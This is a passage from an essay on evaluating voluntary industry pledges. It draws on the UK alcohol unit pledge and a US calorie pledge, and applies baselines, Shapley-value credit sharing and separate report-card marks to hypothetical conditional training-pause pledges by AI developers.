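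Holmes and his co-authors attribute 870 million of the 1.3 billion units to this change in record-keeping. Without those 870 million, the industry would have removed fewer than 500 million units, less than half its target. The department considered the revised data more accurate. If the department was right, brewers had done far more in the first year than anyone had thought. Whether the industry kept its pledge therefore depends on a disputed figure from before the pledge was made.

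The department's formula also relied on people drinking the same volume of beer at a lower strength. Suppose a group of drinkers buys 100 litres of 4.4% beer, which contains 440 units. A brewer launches a 2% beer, and they buy 20 litres of it as well. They now drink 480 units, but the average strength of their beer has dropped to 4%. Applying that drop to the original 100 litres, as the formula does, gives a reduction of 40 units, although the group is drinking 40 more. This probably did not happen on a large scale, because the total volume of beer hardly changed between 2011 and 2013.

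Holmes and colleagues also point to other causes. In 2011 the government raised taxes on strong beer and cut them on weak beer. Beer was already getting weaker, but only from 4.57% alcohol in 2000 to 4.48% in 2010. At that rate, two more years would account for about 80 million units, so the earlier trend matters much less here than it did for calories, and the tax change is a more serious rival explanation.

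In Morning Advertiser's *Drinks industry alcohol unit pledge 'flawed', researchers claim* (2015), Brigid Simmonds of the British Beer and Pub Association defended the department's method of counting, while accepting that many factors influence what people drink. The Portman Group, another industry body, accused the researchers of "clear campaigning objectives". One of the three researchers did advise an institute that works to reduce alcohol harm, as their paper disclosed, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

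Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, asked whether each company would have acted anyway, without using the sales data. They classified 432 actions that companies had proposed in their plans under four of the deal's alcohol pledges. They judged that the deal had brought about 11% of these actions and possibly another 24%, while the remaining 65% had already happened or were under way. For the unit pledge, the first two shares were much higher, at 36% and 43%. Knai and colleagues took the companies' plans at face value, which makes the companies look better, but their result still suggests that the pledge changed what some firms did, even though nobody can verify the billion units.

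Without the pledge, the government might also have set a minimum price per unit of alcohol. According to Gornall (2014), in *Is the billion unit pledge just window dressing?*, the government promised this policy on the same day the pledge appeared. The industry fought the minimum price, reportedly threatening to leave the Responsibility Deal over it, and the government dropped the policy within a year. If the pledge made the policy easier to drop, it could have increased drinking overall. Voluntary limits that AI developers announce shortly before a bill is introduced could likewise make the bill easier to drop.

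### Who should set the baseline, and when

The makers of each pledge could cite an evaluation as evidence of success, but the two evaluators worked under different conditions. The North Carolina researchers had an independent committee of advisers and used commercial sales data that any research group could buy. Before they had the 2012 results, they also published their plan, which included a comparison with eight years of earlier purchases. That comparison produced the unwelcome finding, and the companies could not complain that the researchers had added it afterwards.

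The alcohol evaluation was less independent of the industry. Eleven of the 15 members of the network that ran the alcohol pledges, including its chair, came from alcohol companies or their trade associations, according to a later systems-level analysis also titled *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*. Holmes and colleagues report that the government changed its method after public health representatives had resigned from the monitoring group. The new method analysed each type of drink separately and gave a reduction of 253 million units of alcohol in the first year. The original method, which pooled all drinks, would have given an increase of 359 million.

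The change was reasonable because a shift from beer to wine raises average strength even if every product stays the same. But the department's report did not give this reason, so readers could not tell whether officials had chosen the method because it was better or because it produced a result they preferred. In the second report, the choice of method made little difference.

An outside body should therefore fix the baseline and the method before firms sign, or at the latest before anyone has results. If someone later revises the data for the base year, the evaluator should publish the result under both versions. Evaluators must also measure every year the same way. The calorie researchers first estimated the companies' 2007 sales at 67.3 trillion calories, and later at 60.4 trillion. Comparing the first figure with the 2012 total of 54 trillion would have doubled the apparent fall.

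For AI, the choice of baseline matters in the opposite direction, because activity is rising. Suppose a developer has been quadrupling the computing power it uses for training each year, then pledges to slow down and triples it the next year. Its computing use is three times that of the base year but 25% below the trend. If a chip shortage would have limited it to tripling anyway, the pledge had no effect.

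To detect the last case, an evaluator needs to know what the developer would have done. Developers could confidentially file their planned training runs before signing. They would be tempted to exaggerate their plans so that an ordinary schedule looked like restraint, so the evaluator should compare the plans with chips already ordered and data centres already under construction. Such a filing in the summer of 2026 would have answered the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for its delayed training run.

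### Dividing a result among three firms

A good baseline shows how much a pledge achieved in total, but not how to divide that total among the firms. For example, suppose a shared result is worth 12 and requires firm A and at least one of firms B and C.

A natural test is whether the result would happen without a particular firm. If all three act, the result depends on A, so A gets credit for all 12. A needs only one of the other two, so the result would still happen without B or without C, and neither gets any credit. Yet A would achieve nothing if B and C both stayed out.

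Under this test, a firm is to blame for a failure if the result would have happened had that firm also acted. If only A acts, either B or C could have secured the result by acting too, so each is to blame for the full loss of 12, and the total blame is twice that. If no firm acts, none could have changed the result alone, so none is to blame.

The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids these oddities. If the firms join one at a time, each firm's share of the credit is the amount its arrival adds to the result, averaged over every possible order of joining.

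| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The shares always add up to the total, and firms in the same position get the same share. The method can divide blame too, by imagining the firms that did nothing joining those that acted. The two rules then give these answers:

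| Who acts | Result | "Without this firm" test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | Credit: A 12, B 0, C 0 | Credit: A 8, B 2, C 2 |
| A and B | 12 | Credit: A 12, B 12 | Credit: A 6, B 6 |
| A alone | 0 | Blame: B 12, C 12 | Blame: B 6, C 6 |
| B and C | 0 | Blame: A 12 | Blame: A 12 |
| Nobody | 0 | Blame: none | Blame: A 8, B 2, C 2 |

The "without this firm" test is still the right one for a firm deciding what to do next. If B and C have both refused and will not change their minds, A should know that acting alone will achieve nothing. The test misleads people who use it afterwards to assign credit, because it can count the same 12 twice and leaves out firms that were backing each other up.

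The Shapley value is better for dividing a bill. If developers A, B and C had jointly guaranteed $12 million in case a pause failed, and none of them paused, they could pay $8 million, $2 million and $2 million respectively. But the Shapley value measures how much the result depends on a firm, not how well the firm behaved. A's share is the same whether it joined eagerly or held out for months to extract concessions. The shares also change with company structure. If B and C merged, the new firm and A would both be indispensable, so each would have a share of $6 million, and the new firm's share would be more than the $4 million B and C had together.

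It also needs information that nobody is likely to have. With five developers there are 31 possible groups, and someone would have to estimate what each group could have achieved. For a pause in AI training, at most one of those 31 estimates would be based on experience.

### Grading a developer in separate parts

Neither rule can tell whether a firm kept its word. A fairer report card would mark each developer on three things within its power and record the shared result next to them:

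1. Own conduct. The developer did what it had promised to do regardless of its rivals, and what its conditional pledge required once the trigger was met. Where there is no evidence, the mark should be "unverified", not zero. The audit of the White House commitments in 2025 could not separate the two.
2. The trigger. The developer judged correctly whether the condition was met, given the evidence it could have had at the time, and disclosed its decision and reasons. An honest mistake after a careful check should count for little.
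3. Effort to bring rivals in. The developer made an offer to named rivals on terms it would accept itself, paid for ways to check compliance, or backed a law that would bind it too. Speeches in favour of cooperation earn nothing. Since competition law restricts what rivals may agree, working through a regulator should count as much as a direct offer.
4. The shared result. The evaluator reports what happened, compared with the baseline, but does not mark down a developer that did its part.

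The marks should stay separate. If they were added together, a developer could make up for breaking a pause by lobbying for one. A good result should not raise anyone's mark. The calorie companies, for example, reached their target while falling behind their own earlier trend.

### One failed pause

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign the same pledge in January. Each promises to stop large training runs from 1 March to 1 September, for as long as the other two do. One evaluator can inspect all three. The three developers call this an industry-wide pause, although a fourth, Dale, has refused to sign.

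- On 1 March Alder, Birch and Cedar stop. Dale keeps training.
- On 10 April Birch restarts, citing a rumour that Cedar is training in secret. It doesn't ask the evaluator, and the rumour is false.
- On 20 April Cedar finds out that Birch has restarted and does the same, but continues to tell the public that it has paused.
- On 1 June the evaluator reports both restarts. Alder publishes the report and resumes training.

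Alder had also paid for the evaluator's monitoring equipment and offered Dale the same terms.

| Developer | Own conduct | Trigger | Effort to bring rivals in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Kept its pledge and stopped for 92 days | Judged correctly and disclosed | Strong |
| Birch | Broke its pledge | Misjudged on a rumour, but disclosed | None beyond signing |
| Cedar | Kept its pledge to stop, then misled the public | Judged correctly, but concealed | None beyond signing |
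| Dale | Made no pledge and trained throughout | None to judge | Refused Alder's offer |

The result is the same for all four. The three signatories were all paused at the same time for 40 of the planned 184 days, and the industry as a whole never paused.

The plans the developers filed beforehand show that Alder and Cedar were ready to start training on 1 March, but Birch was waiting for chips due on 10 April. Birch therefore gave up nothing during its 40 days, and restarted on the first day it could have trained. The timing gives the evaluator good reason to ask whether the rumour was a pretext, though it does not prove that it was.

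Under the "without this firm" test, nobody would be to blame for the failure of the industry-wide pause. Birch could argue that Dale was training anyway, and Dale could argue that Birch would have broken the pause even if Dale had joined. Neither firm escapes blame under the separate marks.

If the rumour had been true, Birch would have been free to restart and its first mark would improve, but its second would stay low because it acted without making an easy check. If the evaluator's own equipment had wrongly shown that Cedar was training, Birch would have broken its pledge through no real fault of its own, and a fair grader would attribute that to the equipment.

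Effort is the hardest part to grade because a developer can fake it, for example by making an elaborate offer that it knows everyone will reject. A grader can ask whether the offer required the developer to give anything up and whether the developer changed its terms in response to objections, but the grade will still depend partly on judgement.

The food companies promised a joint total, so nobody could judge any one company on its own conduct. Holmes and colleagues recommended replacing the billion-unit target with facts about each firm, such as which products it had introduced or weakened and how much of each it sold. Joint pledges by AI developers would need a similar list of what each developer must do.

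### If every developer waits for the others

Four developers that have each signed "I pause if you pause" can all keep training without breaking their word. They would all get full marks on the first two parts of this scheme while the race continued, so the scheme might seem to excuse everyone if nobody pauses.

The third part is meant for this case. A developer that has named a starting date, accepted inspection and told its rivals what it would count as a pause has done something the others have not. A developer should get a low mark if it signed a conditional pledge and then did nothing, or if it set a condition that could never be met, such as a halt by every company in the world. This lets outsiders check whether a developer meets Goodin's requirement of genuine willingness.

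All four developers might still make serious offers and fail to agree, perhaps because none can verify what the others are doing. It would then be wrong to blame any of them, and good marks for all four alongside a failed result would be strong evidence that voluntary pledges are not enough. The evaluator should therefore publish the result prominently, even though it does not count against anyone.

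### Firms that promise more than silent rivals

The other objection is that any scheme for judging pledges punishes the firms that make them. A developer that promises ten safety measures and delivers eight has broken two promises, but a rival that promises nothing and takes two of the same measures has broken none. Google's releases in the autumn of 2026 broke no promise, while Anthropic faced accusations of bad faith for withdrawing one.

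The remedy is to mark every developer's conduct against the same list, whether or not it promised anything. In this example, the first developer gets eight marks and its rival gets two. Broken promises should still count against a developer, because other people may have relied on them, but not so much that developers would do better by promising nothing.

How much is a matter of arithmetic. Let each measure a developer takes earn 1 mark, and each broken promise lose *k* marks. A developer that makes a promise delivers the measure with probability *p*, and without the promise it would have delivered with probability *q*. Its expected mark is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) if it promises and *q* if it stays silent, so promising pays when

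*p* − *q* > *k*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a promise would raise a sincere developer's chance of delivering from 50% to 80%. The developer gains by promising as long as *k*, the penalty for a broken promise, is below 1.5. If *k* is 0.5, it can expect 0.7 marks if it promises and 0.5 if it doesn't. An insincere developer, whose chance stays at 50% either way, can expect only 0.25 if it promises. A moderate penalty therefore encourages promises that change what a firm does and discourages empty ones, while a penalty of 2 would discourage both developers from promising.

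Silent firms have another advantage, since they usually publish less about what they do. If "unverified" carried no consequences, secrecy would be the safest policy. The report card should show how many entries a developer has left unverified, so that customers and regulators can draw their own conclusions.

### Leaders, latecomers and firms that never signed

Market leaders are like firm A in the example, because the result usually depends on them more than on anyone else. A leader can often pause and stay ahead, since a six-week pause uses up only an eighth of a twelve-month lead. A leader that far ahead may contribute the most to the result while giving up the least, so a grader should not treat its importance as evidence of sacrifice. But it also has more influence over its rivals than anyone else, so it is fair to expect more from it under the third part.

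A firm that joins after others have already secured a result can still provide insurance in case one of them breaks its pledge. Suppose the result requires A and at least one of B and C. A is certain to keep its pledge, while B and C each have an independent 80% chance of doing so. With only A and B, the result has an 80% chance of surviving. If C joins, the chance rises to 96% (1 − 0.2²). If the result is worth 12, the extra 16 percentage points are worth 1.92, close to the 2 that C receives under the Shapley value.

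Developers that start working on safety late can look better than they deserve if they are graded only on improvement. A developer that spends 2% of its budget on safety can double that share to 4% far more easily than one at 10% can reach 20%. The EU's mass-adjusted limits on car emissions avoided this problem because they did not depend on a manufacturer's past emissions. Grading all AI developers against the same list of measures also avoids it, and works for new companies with no past record.

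Firms that never sign are not necessarily free-riders. In the calorie case, it was the non-signatories that did better than their earlier trend. A developer may also have a sound reason not to sign, for example if its larger rivals drafted a threshold that suits their own models, or if nobody invited it to take part. It should then say what terms it would accept. If Dale had offered to join on condition that a public body ran the inspections, and the other three had turned it down, they would share the blame for the missing fourth signature.
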